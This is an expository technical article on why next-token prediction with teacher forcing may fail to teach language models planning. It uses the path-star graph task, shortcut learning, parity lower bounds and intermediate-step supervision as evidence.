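# Why training on next-token prediction may fail to teach a model intermediate goals

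## Next-token training and the path-finding task used to test it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is. Developers train it on existing writing, adjusting the network to give more probability to whatever actually came next. To generate text, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the end, and repeats the process on the longer text.

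Some answers require work before the first word. The first step of a proof depends on where the proof is going, and the first turn of a route depends on the destination. Researchers disagree about whether training on next-token prediction alone teaches a model to do this work internally. Since 2024, much of the debate has centred on a small puzzle about finding a path through a graph. The puzzle is easy, but standard training fails to teach models to solve it.

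### Tokens, loss and teacher forcing

The pieces of text are called tokens. They are usually made by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, so ab becomes d and the string shortens to dcddc. Then dc becomes e, which leaves ede. On internet text, byte-pair encoding produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and common words usually become single tokens. In the puzzle below, each number is one token.

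Write a sequence as $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The next-token loss, as Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, define it, is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_T}{T}, \qquad \text{where } \ell_t = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

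The next-token prediction loss is the average of minus the log probability that the model gives to each correct next token. A token given probability 1 contributes zero, one given 1/2 contributes about 0.69, and one given 1/100 contributes about 4.6. Because the loss is an unweighted average, a token that the whole answer depends on has the same weight as one that is easy to guess. When a sequence consists of a question and an answer, experimenters often average over the answer alone, since a randomly generated question is unpredictable.

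Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each parameter, the training program computes how the loss would change if the parameter changed slightly, moves the parameter a small amount in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of examples. Each step uses only the slope of the loss at the current parameters, so training will not reach a much better setting unless the slope leads towards it.

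During training, the model receives the correct earlier tokens at every position, even where it would have predicted a different token. This is called teacher forcing. Suppose the right answer is 3, 6, 0. The model gets the question and 3, and has to predict 6. It then gets the question, 3 and 6, and has to predict 0, even if it would have written 7 after the 3. During generation, the model gets its own earlier tokens instead, so a wrong 7 stays in the input for the next prediction.

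Most of the networks in this debate are transformers, which consist mainly of attention layers. Each token position holds a vector. In an attention layer, every position compares its vector with the vectors at its own and earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average. Huang and colleagues use a stripped-down version for their proofs:

$$\text{attn}(X; W) = \text{softmax}(\text{MASK}(X W X^\top))\, X.$$

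The rows of $X$ are the position vectors, the learned matrix $W$ determines which vectors count as a match, the mask blocks later positions, and the softmax function produces the weights. Two such layers are enough for a lookup that finds where a token occurred before and fetches its neighbour. Chains of lookups generally need more layers.

### What next-token probabilities can express

It may seem that a system producing one token at a time could never express a plan. The chain rule of probability shows that this is wrong:

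$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The probability of a whole sequence equals the probability of its first token, times that of its second token given the first, and so on to the end. This holds for any distribution over sequences, so a generator with exactly the right next-token probabilities would reproduce the distribution exactly. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a lower next-token loss means a higher probability for the whole sequence. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) adds that factorizing from right to left is as valid as from left to right, though the two can differ greatly in difficulty.

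The rule guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but they can still be hard to compute. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can easily generate true sentences of this type by choosing the primes first, multiplying them, and printing the product before the factors. A model that continues the sentence from left to right has to factor the number. In the path puzzle, too, the part written last is easy to decide first, although the computation is trivial next to factoring.

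### Representing, learning and generating

Discussions of next-token prediction often conflate three questions. Can the network represent the solution, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the right answers? Can gradient descent find that setting? And can the model carry out the solution at generation time, when it has only its own output to build on?

Transformers can represent a solution to the path puzzle. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, wrote solutions in RASP, a small programming language in which every valid program corresponds to at least one transformer. One of these programs fits the decoder-only transformer, the standard type for language models, in which a position can draw only on earlier positions. Frydenlund notes that such a proof leaves open whether training would ever produce that transformer. Ma and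 Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, show that for any $k \geq 3$, a transformer with $k$ layers can implement a graph search that looks $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, or 3 steps for four layers and 33 for eight. Their theorem about learning, however, covers only a two-layer model trained on curated data in which the search appears move by move.

Cao and Vempala also prove an encouraging result for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. If such a network, at a suitably chosen size, has minimized the next-token loss, then no checker of bounded size can tell $k$ tokens of its output from $k$ tokens of real text. The theorem assumes that the loss has been minimized, and most of the dispute is about whether gradient descent achieves this on a given task.

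Generation has had more public attention because of an argument that the AI researcher Yann LeCun popularized in 2023. Suppose every token has the same independent chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Then an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $n = 200$, this is $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$, so the chance of at least one error is about 87%, and it is higher for longer answers.

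The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are poor. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context, and they argue that the other tokens become easier to predict as context builds up. If 18 of the 200 tokens carried the 1% risk and the rest carried none, the chance of an error would drop from 87% to about 17%. Dependence between errors can also make accuracy fall faster than the simple formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this could happen on long repetitive tasks, where earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones.

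*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), which introduced the path puzzle, raises a more basic objection than compounding errors. The compounding argument assumes a model that gets each step right 99% of the time when the preceding steps are correct. Such a model has learned the task and makes occasional mistakes in carrying out a good plan, so a program that checks the output and backs up after a mistake might well correct them. Bachmann and Nagarajan worry that teacher forcing may never produce such an accurate predictor, even for new problems of exactly the kind used in training. A checker could still try every possible first step, but then the checker would be doing the planning. Compounding also has little effect in their puzzle, since a small transformer completed paths of length 40 almost without error once they supplied the first step.

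### The path-star task

A graph here is a set of numbered nodes connected by arrows, called edges. In a path-star graph, several paths of equal length, called arms, leave one start node and never meet. One arm, picked at random, ends in the goal. The model receives the edges in shuffled order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the arm that connects them. Each graph's nodes are numbered at random, so a number has no meaning beyond the edges it appears in. With $D$ arms of $M$ nodes each, counting the start, the graph has $D(M-1)+1$ nodes.

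Huang and colleagues give a very small instance, which will serve as the running example. The input is

3, 7, 6, 0, 7, 2, 3, 6, 0, 3

The first eight numbers, taken in pairs, are the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. The last two are the goal, 0, and the start, 3. Put in order, the edges form two arms:

3 → 7 → 2
3 → 6 → 0

The answer is 3, 6, 0.

Finding the path forwards from the start requires a search. Two edges leave node 3, one to 7 and one to 6, and looking at either edge alone doesn't reveal which is correct. The only way to choose is to follow the arms to their ends. Node 7 leads to 2, which is not the goal, and node 6 leads to 0, which is. With ten long arms, there would be ten chains to follow. There are no choices to make when working backwards from the goal, because exactly one edge enters node 0, from 6, and exactly one enters 6, from 3, the start. Reversing this trace gives the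 answer, and extra arms don't add steps.

The task is difficult because the model must write the node right after the start (the "first node") before the rest of the arm, but the backward trace finds that node last. The first node is also the only real choice in the task. Once the model has written 6, only one edge leaves it, which leads to 0.

Arms this short make the problem look easier than it is, because the first node is the goal's direct neighbour and one lookup finds it. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore list very short arms among the cases that a model can learn, and Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, leave them out of their tests because they require no lookahead. A graph from Frydenlund's 2024 paper has arms one node longer. They are 4→8→2→7, 4→9→1→3 and 4→5→10→6, with start 4 and goal 7. To write 8 after the 4, the model must first find that 2 precedes 7 and then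 that 8 precedes 2. Node 2 is an intermediate step, meaning a result that the model must compute to reach the answer, whether or not it writes it out. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) describes the general case in the same way, as what looks like one ordinary next-token prediction but requires more lookahead as the arm gets longer.

A model can't get around this by memorizing examples. Bachmann and Nagarajan drew node numbers from 0 to 99 and trained on 200,000 graphs. A graph with two arms of five nodes has on the order of $10^{18}$ possible assignments of the numbers and the goal, even before the edges are shuffled, so a test graph is practically always new.

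In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, standard models did no better than choosing an arm at random, with about 50% right for two arms and about 20% for five. Nearly all of them succeeded when the required answer was the same arm written in reverse. The failure is puzzling because the backward solution repeats one simple lookup, transformers can represent it, and every training example gives the correct arm in full. More data does not seem to help. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, still found failure on graphs of nine nodes after 100 million freshly generated examples. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) infers that the fault lies in optimization under the next-token objective, since the solution is simple and a transformer can learn it when trained to predict several future tokens at once.

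Xu and colleagues found where the failure begins by training a small transformer to output only the first node. It beat chance for most numbers of arms when each arm had three nodes beyond the start, but not when each had four, even with a larger network. This agrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan's result, since their shortest arms had four nodes beyond the start. Xu and colleagues also trained language models to write out the backward trace before answering. After only 20 training updates, these models solved graphs that needed twenty steps of lookahead. The lookups are thus easy to learn when the model writes them out, but very hard to discover when it has to do them internally.

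## The view that a local shortcut uses up the training signal

Bachmann and Nagarajan trace the failure to a side effect of teacher forcing. Because the input contains the correct earlier nodes at every position, a model can predict most of an arm without working out where the arm leads. They argue that the model learns this easy method first, and that the remaining training signal is too weak to teach it how to choose the first node.

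### How the shortcut predicts the later nodes

Suppose a graph has five arms, each with four nodes after the start. The correct arm is s → a → b → c → g, where s is the start and g is the goal. The model has to write a, b, c and g.

When the model predicts b during training, the input already contains a. The model could work backwards from the goal, finding that c precedes g and that b precedes c. But it could also take a local shortcut by finding the only edge that leaves a, a → b, and copying the node at its end. The shortcut takes one step whether the model is predicting b, c or g. It doesn't use the goal, and it is always right if the preceding node is right.

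Transformers learn such lookups readily. Bachmann and Nagarajan compare this one to an induction head, a small attention circuit for looking up a token's neighbour. They call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to tap out the answers to sums. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) recounts that Hans was only responding to signals his trainer gave unconsciously. Under teacher forcing, the model similarly relies on the revealed nodes.

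Frydenlund's 2024 training curves, for graphs with three arms of this length, show the order in which a model learns the nodes. It learns the goal early because the goal appears in the question and is always last in the answer, so the model can copy it. It then learns the remaining nodes through the lookup, except the first, where its accuracy on new graphs stays at chance.

### What the average loss hides

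A model that has learned only the shortcut can still narrow down the first node. Five edges leave the start, so there are five candidates, and without tracing the arms the best it can do is give each a probability of 1/5. The first node then costs $-\log(1/5) = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The other three nodes cost about 0, so the mean loss is

$$\frac{1.61 + 0 + 0 + 0}{4} \approx 0.40.$$

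An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 node numbers has a mean loss of $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$. The model with the shortcut has therefore removed about 91% of the loss. Under teacher forcing it also predicts 80% of the tokens correctly, since it is right a fifth of the time at a and always at b, c and g. But it gets only 20% of whole arms right, because when it picks the wrong first node, it follows the wrong arm to its end.

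Longer arms make the problem even less visible when loss and accuracy are averaged over tokens. With two arms of 19 nodes after the start, the loss on the first node is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The mean loss is about 0.04 and token accuracy is about 97%, although the model still picks the wrong arm half the time.

### Why a fitted node stops teaching

A network gives every possible token $v$ a score $z_v$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_v$. If the correct token is $y$, the loss is $\ell = -\log p_y$, and its slope with respect to each score is

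$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The gradient for any parameter $\theta$ is the sum of these slopes, each multiplied by the effect of $\theta$ on that score:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \sum_v \left(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y]\right) \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial \theta}.$$

When the correct token has probability 0.2, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is −0.8. When it has probability 0.999, the slope is −0.001, 800 times smaller. This small factor scales the gradient for every parameter in the network, including those that might have learned something more useful from the same token.

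In the example, finding c by working back from the goal takes one lookup, finding b takes two and finding a takes three. A model that had to find b and c this way would therefore be trained on most of the computation it needs for a. Once the shortcut predicts b and c almost perfectly, their gradients nearly vanish, so they provide almost no signal for learning that computation.

*Gradient Starvation* describes the same effect in ordinary classifiers. In its simplest experiment, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points in a plane. In one arrangement, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout and a different optimizer did not change this. The paper's theorem covers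 a simplified network with two classes and two features, so it supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's account only by analogy. The analogy is close because the lookup and the backward trace also predict the same token, and the lookup is much quicker to learn.

The first node is in a different position. Its loss stays at 1.61 nats and every example still produces a sizeable gradient, but the gradients from different examples cancel. Consider the score of any one candidate. In the fifth of graphs where that candidate is correct, its slope is −0.8, and in the other four fifths it is +0.2. The average is

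$$0.2 \times (-0.8) + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.$$

A consistent direction appears only if the network already computes something that correlates with the right arm. A half-learned backward trace may not correlate with it, because one wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node and makes the rest of the trace wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, under simplifying assumptions, that the time needed to find the whole chain from the first node alone grows exponentially with the chain's length. They call the first node the "indecipherable token" and acknowledge that their overall argument is empirical and conceptual, without a formal proof.

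### The experiments

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested three networks. They trained two from scratch, GPT-Mini, which is a 12-layer transformer, and Mamba, which is a recurrent network with no attention layers. The third, GPT-2 large, is a 36-layer language model already trained on ordinary text. Testing Mamba shows whether the problem is specific to transformers. For each graph shape, they trained the networks on 200,000 examples and tested them on new graphs of the same shape.

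Training continued until the models fitted the training data perfectly. Networks sometimes begin to generalize long after they have memorized their examples, so the models that needed less compute trained for up to 500 passes through the data, or 100 million presentations. GPT-2 large usually needed about ten passes. On graphs with five arms, GPT-Mini completed 19.1% of the test paths, GPT-2 large 19.4% and Mamba 20.2%, where chance is 20%. On graphs with two arms, all three scored between 48% and 50%, whether the arms had 4 nodes after the start or 19. The models must therefore have fitted the training graphs perfectly by memorizing the first node of each path.

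Frydenlund repeated the experiment in 2024 with ten times as many graphs, reshuffling the edges on every pass. A six-layer transformer failed in all 11 runs for each number of arms from two to five.

To check that the models used the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan set the first node of the answer to a random neighbour of the start node and let the model continue. A model that relies on the lookup should follow that arm to its end, even when the arm misses the goal. For graphs with up to ten arms, the three models did so between 95.9% and 100% of the time. This shows that they had learned the lookup, but not that the lookup caused the failure, because a model that could also choose the first node correctly might still follow whichever arm it was given.

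Bachmann and Nagarajan also removed the later nodes from the answer and trained GPT-2 large to predict the first node alone. This made the shortcut useless, but accuracy stayed at chance (18.9% for five arms). Frydenlund found the same with the smaller transformer. The first node is therefore hard to learn from its own label, even without the shortcut. On Bachmann and Nagarajan's account, the shortcut does harm because it stops the other nodes from helping the model learn the first. Frydenlund reports that one of the two confirmed this reading in correspondence.

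### Blanking out or reversing the answer

If the later nodes could help, they should do so once the shortcut is unavailable. Teacherless training arranges this by replacing the revealed answer tokens with identical blanks. The model receives the question followed by a row of blanks, and it must predict the whole arm from the question. The targets stay the same, and so does the form of the loss:

$$L_{\text{teacherless}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid \text{question}, \text{blanks}),$$

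where $r_1, \dots, r_T$ are the nodes of the answer. At test time the model again receives blanks and predicts all the nodes together. Bachmann and Nagarajan borrowed the method from work on faster text generation.

The other intervention keeps teacher forcing but reverses the answer, so the model writes g, c, b, a, s. This is the order of the backward trace, so after copying the goal the model needs only one lookup per node.

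The results for GPT-2 large, as percentages of test graphs, show how much the format matters. The column for the first node alone gives the accuracy at that node, and the column for a random first node gives the share of cases in which the model followed the arm it was given.

| Arms × nodes after the start | Chance | Next-token training | Random first node | First node alone | Teacherless | Reversed |
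|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 4 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.8 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 × 19 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.7 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 19.4 | 100 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 × 4 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 × 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Under next-token training with twenty arms, the models struggled to fit even the training data. The 3.5% and 0.0% in that row are hard to reconcile, since a model that never continued an arm correctly should not have completed any.

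The best evidence for this account is in the row for five arms. In all three forms of forward training, the model must find the first node without seeing any later part of the arm. Accuracy is 18.9% when the later nodes are not targets. Adding them under teacher forcing, which reveals each node's predecessor, leaves accuracy at 19.4%. Adding them with the predecessors blanked out raises it to 99.0%. The later nodes therefore contain enough information to teach the task, but the model learns almost nothing from them under teacher forcing.

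The order of learning is also consistent with this view. When GPT-2 large was trained without teacher forcing on graphs with five arms, its accuracy rose earlier for nodes nearer the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the model first learned to find the goal's neighbour, which takes one lookup, and then worked backward from it to each earlier node. To write the first node, the model must already have computed the rest of the arm internally.

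Teacherless training still failed in many cases. GPT-2 large also solved two arms of nine nodes, with 98.8% accuracy, but scored zero on the longest arms and on the graph with the most arms. GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graph, and Mamba solved none. In most of these failures the models could not fit even the training examples, presumably because every target was now difficult. The successes are also hard to interpret, because blanking the answer removes the shortcut but also turns the later nodes into shorter versions of the first-node problem. Frydenlund argued in 2025 that these shorter problems explain the successes, since some other changes to training succeed with the shortcut still available.

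With the answer reversed, all three models scored above 96% on every shape except the one with twenty arms, which only GPT-2 large solved. So the networks, the optimizer and the amount of data were sufficient for learning the backward lookup. But reversal also makes looking up the next node from a revealed neighbour the correct method at every step after the goal, so the model never has to chain several lookups internally. The result therefore shows that the difficulty lies in the first node of the forward answer, but it doesn't show that the shortcut causes that difficulty.

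Bachmann and Nagarajan found a milder version of the pattern in the addition of three-digit numbers. GPT-Mini learned fastest when the digits of the sum came in reverse order, slightly more slowly with teacherless training, and slowest in the normal format. They could not identify a shortcut as exactly as in the graph, but they suggest that the leading digits carry some information about the later ones. For instance, when two random single digits add up to ten or more, the last digit of the sum is 0 in 9 of 45 cases, compared with 1 of 55 when the sum is below ten.

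### Why more graphs of the same kind do not help

More data would not provide counterexamples to the local shortcut, because in every path-star graph the node after b is the one that b's outgoing edge leads to. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore argue that a model could fit the later nodes this way even with infinite training data. By contrast, if a classifier identifies cows by the grass behind them, pictures of cows on beaches will raise its loss and push it towards a better rule. Bachmann and Nagarajan also point out that familiar shortcuts connect the question to the answer and usually fail when the test data differ from the training data, while the local shortcut connects parts of the answer to each other and leads to failure even when the two are the same kind of data.

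Training on additional graphs prevents a model from reaching zero training loss by memorizing the first node of each example. But the loss on the first node remains at 1.61 nats, and its gradients still cancel. The failures on millions of fresh examples are consistent with this prediction.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the failure as holding unless data or compute is exponentially large. With enough examples, for instance, a model could in principle memorize the first node's position in the input for every possible order of the edges, whatever the node numbers are. Two arms of four nodes have 8 edges, which can be ordered in $8! = 40{,}320$ ways. That is fewer than the 200,000 training examples, yet the models did not learn these positions even in this case. Five such arms have 20 edges and about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders.

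Changing the structure of the graphs has more effect. Huang and colleagues replaced the arms with a binary tree, in which the revealed node no longer determines the next one because the path keeps branching. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, which it had not done on the star graph, though training on several future tokens still did better. The shortcut account predicts this improvement. But the tree also gives the model a new choice at each branching, with a shorter search each time, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing the shortcut and how much from making the problems easier.

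In an undated *FAQ* about the 2024 paper, Nagarajan agrees that the striking failure requires paths that do not branch, and he expects a model to solve the task if the training graphs vary in complexity. He still argues that even when a model eventually recovers from the shortcut, the training it received while relying on it may have taught it little, and he cites the addition experiment as an example. To readers whose favourite language model solved the puzzle easily, he replies that the experiment is about whether next-token training on many demonstrations is guaranteed to teach a skill that current models lack.

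### The conjecture about stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same thing happens when models learn from fiction. In their example, Alex and Bob are friends who want to defeat an evil king. Bob suddenly attacks Alex and loses. As he dies, Bob reveals that he is a double agent who had orders to defeat Alex and failed on purpose. He then gives Alex the information he needs to defeat the king. The writer must have planned this revelation before writing the attack.

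A model trained on the story is given the attack and the confession before it has to predict the resolution, so it can fit the resolution by simple deduction from them, just as it fits a later node from the node before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the resolution then no longer teaches the model how to set up the attack, and that the model learns to treat the attack as an arbitrary event. Such a model would generate conflicts without planning how to resolve them, then force contrived resolutions onto them, however many novels it was trained on. Bachmann and Nagarajan present this as speculation that is hard to test, and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation.

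Frydenlund doubted this from the start. In the 2024 paper, Frydenlund expected the problem in tasks where a model must rebuild a graph from shuffled edges, and was sceptical about other tasks. By 2025 Frydenlund had found several small changes that made the path-star task learnable, and called the conjecture "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". A failure that disappears when the graphs vary slightly is unlikely to occur in fiction, where plots differ in length and some surprises resolve within a sentence. The comparison with the graph is also loose on its central point, the loss that remains. A revealed node completely determines the next node, so the loss on that next node falls to zero, but an attack and a confession leave many resolutions possible, so the loss on the resolution stays above zero and can still provide a training signal.

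This objection also rests on graph experiments, and neither side tested stories. Nagarajan and colleagues later tested the idea on small tasks with measurable results. In one, a model trains on triplets, each made up of two "siblings" followed by the "parent" that connects them, and must then produce new triplets. They compare the parent to the punchline of a pun, which comes last although the writer has to choose it first. They fine-tuned Gemma, a language model with two billion parameters, on this and three similar tasks. Teacherless training produced more valid, new and distinct triplets and patterns than next-token training, and fewer copies of the training examples. But the models trained on next-token prediction did learn the tasks to some extent, and Nagarajan and colleagues describe the gap as inefficient use of data, unlike the complete failure on path-star graphs.

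## Why a chain of hidden steps is hard to learn from its end result

GPT-2 large stayed at chance even when the first node was its only target, so that prediction is hard even when the shortcut plays no part. The rival accounts of the path-star failure largely agree that it is hard because the model has to carry out several steps internally and the loss scores only the result. A chain with one wrong step therefore scores no better than a chain in which every step is wrong. The accounts disagree about why training doesn't break the chain into parts that the model could learn one at a time.

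### The search argument

Bachmann and Nagarajan describe the model as assembling a program from candidate operations. One candidate might find a node in the edge list and return the token just before it, and another might return the token two places before it. In the running example, the edges are 3, 7, 6, 0, 7, 2, 3, 6 and the goal is 0. Applied to the 0, the first operation returns 6, the correct predecessor, while the second returns 7, which is on the other arm. Correct lookups after that can't fix the mistake.

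Suppose a chain has five steps and each step can be any of ten operations, which makes $10^5 = 100{,}000$ possible programs. If every wrong program has the same loss, a failed attempt rules out only that program, and a search needs about 50,000 attempts on average. If each step has its own score, the learner can try the ten operations for one step, keep the best and move on to the next, which takes at most 50 trials. With ten steps, there are 10 billion possible programs, but a learner with a score for each step needs at most 100 trials.

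Their Proposition 3 generalizes this. Suppose a task requires composing $\ell$ operations from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of candidates with discrete outputs, and changing any one operation completely changes each of the first $k$ tokens of the answer. Then learning the task from those $k$ tokens alone takes time $\Omega(|\mathcal{C}|^{\ell})$, which is at least proportional to the number of possible sequences of operations. In the path-star task, $k$ is 1 because only the first node still provides a training signal once the model has learned the shortcut.

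The proposition assumes a learner with no head start. Bachmann and Nagarajan exclude models that saw the steps during earlier training, very short chains, and graphs small enough to memorize. They also exclude a learner biased towards repeating one operation, since it would have only $|\mathcal{C}|$ programs to try, or ten in the example. The backward trace does repeat a single lookup, so they concede that the proposition may not apply to their own task, and they suggest variants in which the steps differ. However, a standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, so a lookup learned in one layer doesn't automatically become available in the next.

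The proposition is an unproven intuition about search, in which training amounts to guessing whole programs. Gradient descent instead adjusts a blend of operations and can improve a blend that is only partly right. A simplified calculation suggests that the signal for doing so is weak. If each of the five steps starts as an even mix of ten candidates, the correct chain contributes $0.1^5 = 0.00001$ of the output. The slope of that contribution with respect to one step's correct weight is the product of the other four weights, $0.1^4 = 0.0001$. If the other four steps were already right, the slope would be 1, or 10,000 times larger. The loss surface is therefore not perfectly flat, but the slope that training has to follow is very slight.

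### Parity

Learning theorists have studied this situation through a problem called parity. The input is a string of $d$ random bits, and the label is whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of the positions is even or odd. Flipping any bit in that subset flips the label, so a learner that knows all but one of the subset's positions still predicts no better than chance.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer on random parities. The network was wide enough to represent all of them. Its accuracy after a fixed number of updates fell as the number of input bits, $d$, grew, and at around 30 bits it did no better than chance in reasonable time.

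Their theorem explains the failure by asking how much the gradient depends on which target is the right one. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a collection of possible targets, $p_w$ the network's output with weights $w$, and $F_h(w)$ its average loss when the target is $h$. Suppose that any two targets are uncorrelated, that each has mean square at most 1, and that the mean squared length of $\nabla p_w$ is at most $G(w)^2$. Then, for a target drawn at random,

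$$\mathbb{E}_h \left\| \nabla F_h(w) - \mathbb{E}_{h'} \nabla F_{h'}(w) \right\|^2 \le \frac{G(w)^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}.$$

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with squared loss, where

$$\nabla F_h(w) = \mathbb{E}_x[p_w(x) \nabla p_w(x)] - \mathbb{E}_x[h(x) \nabla p_w(x)].$$

The first term is the same for every target. The second term measures how strongly the target correlates with the network's sensitivity to each weight. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular axes, and the squared projections of a vector onto perpendicular axes add up to no more than its squared length. The average squared projection across the targets is therefore at most $1/|\mathcal{H}|$ of that squared length.

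There are $2^d$ parities on $d$ bits, and any two different ones are uncorrelated because they agree on exactly half of all inputs. With 30 bits, the gradient typically deviates from its average over all targets by at most $G/2^{15}$, or about 1/33,000 of $G$, and with 60 bits by at most about a billionth of $G$. The gradient is then practically the same whichever subset is correct. The bound applies to any architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not avoid it. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends this kind of bound to targets that are only almost pairwise independent.

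A tiny signal prevents learning only if something obscures it, so Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, give the learner gradients with a small error. They consider hidden subsets whose size grows in proportion to $d$, and labels of +1 and −1, so a model that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1. If the training set and the precision of the gradients are both exponential in $d$, any method that requests only polynomially many gradients still has expected squared error of at least $1 - e^{-\Omega(d)}$. The proof follows the same reasoning, with an extra step because different parities look slightly correlated on a finite sample. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker for training sets of polynomial size.

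These lower bounds are proven only for a class of algorithms. Kim and Suzuki point out that the bounds require the small errors to be chosen adversarially, which ordinary rounding errors are not. The bounds also require the learner to work from averages over the training set. Gaussian elimination, which treats each example as a linear equation, solves parity with about $d$ examples and $d^3$ operations. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that even stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time, given small enough batches and a carefully constructed starting network that doesn't depend on the hidden subset. Common training practice, with larger batches and random starting weights, looks more like the setting of the lower bounds than like that construction.

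### Supplying the intermediate results

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested the effect of labeling the intermediate steps. Each input was a set of $k$ small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the answer was the parity of the slopes. One network scored each image and a second combined the scores. When they trained on the final answer alone, learning slowed as $k$ grew, and for large enough $k$, 20,000 updates brought no visible progress. When they added the slope labels, training was much faster, and they stopped it after 2,500 updates. They found that training on the final answer alone produced noisier and less informative gradients.

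This left open whether intermediate labels can guarantee success. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that they can. The researchers put the intermediate results between the input and the answer and trained a recurrent network with teacher forcing. If the hidden subset has eight bits, the sequence lists the parities of four pairs, then of two groups of four, then of all eight, so each result depends on only two earlier tokens.

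In the theorem, each step applies a simple function to at most $N$ earlier tokens. A wide enough network can reach any chosen error rate $\epsilon$ in a number of updates polynomial in the sequence length and $1/\epsilon$. That number grows exponentially with $N$, so each step has to use few tokens, but there can be many steps.

The proof uses an existing convergence theorem, which guarantees that the network learns each step when the earlier results in its input are correct. At test time the network has to use its own results instead, but the final answer can be wrong only if at least one step goes wrong. The error rate of the final answer is therefore at most the sum of the steps' error rates. For example, if each of 31 steps fails 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time.

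Wies and colleagues extend the result to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, because such a computation breaks down into small steps. They also show that these functions include some that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples that omit the steps. This lower bound is much broader than the ones for gradient methods, but it depends on unproven assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory. It cannot apply to parity, because Gaussian elimination learns parity quickly. As practical evidence that the steps help, they cite an experiment on adding eight-digit numbers in which written intermediate calculations raised accuracy from about 35% to over 99%.

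Kim and Suzuki proved a sharper result for a one-layer transformer. With somewhat more than $d^2$ examples and teacher forcing on the intermediate parities, a single gradient update brings the error close to zero when $d$ is large. Suppose step $m$ should multiply the earlier values $x_a$ and $x_b$, where every value is +1 or −1. Then $x_m x_a x_b = 1$ in every example, so its average is 1. For any other pair of positions, the product is +1 or −1 at random and averages near zero. The gradient contains these averages, so the first update moves attention to the two correct positions.

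The network is purpose-built, since its attention depends only on position and a fixed function turns the average of two values into their product. The proven advantage of learning with steps is exponential only when there are exponentially many examples, and it is modest when the number is polynomial. With about $d^{11+\epsilon}$ examples, the lower bound for a learner without steps is only a little more than $d^{\epsilon/4}$ updates, compared with one update for a learner with them.

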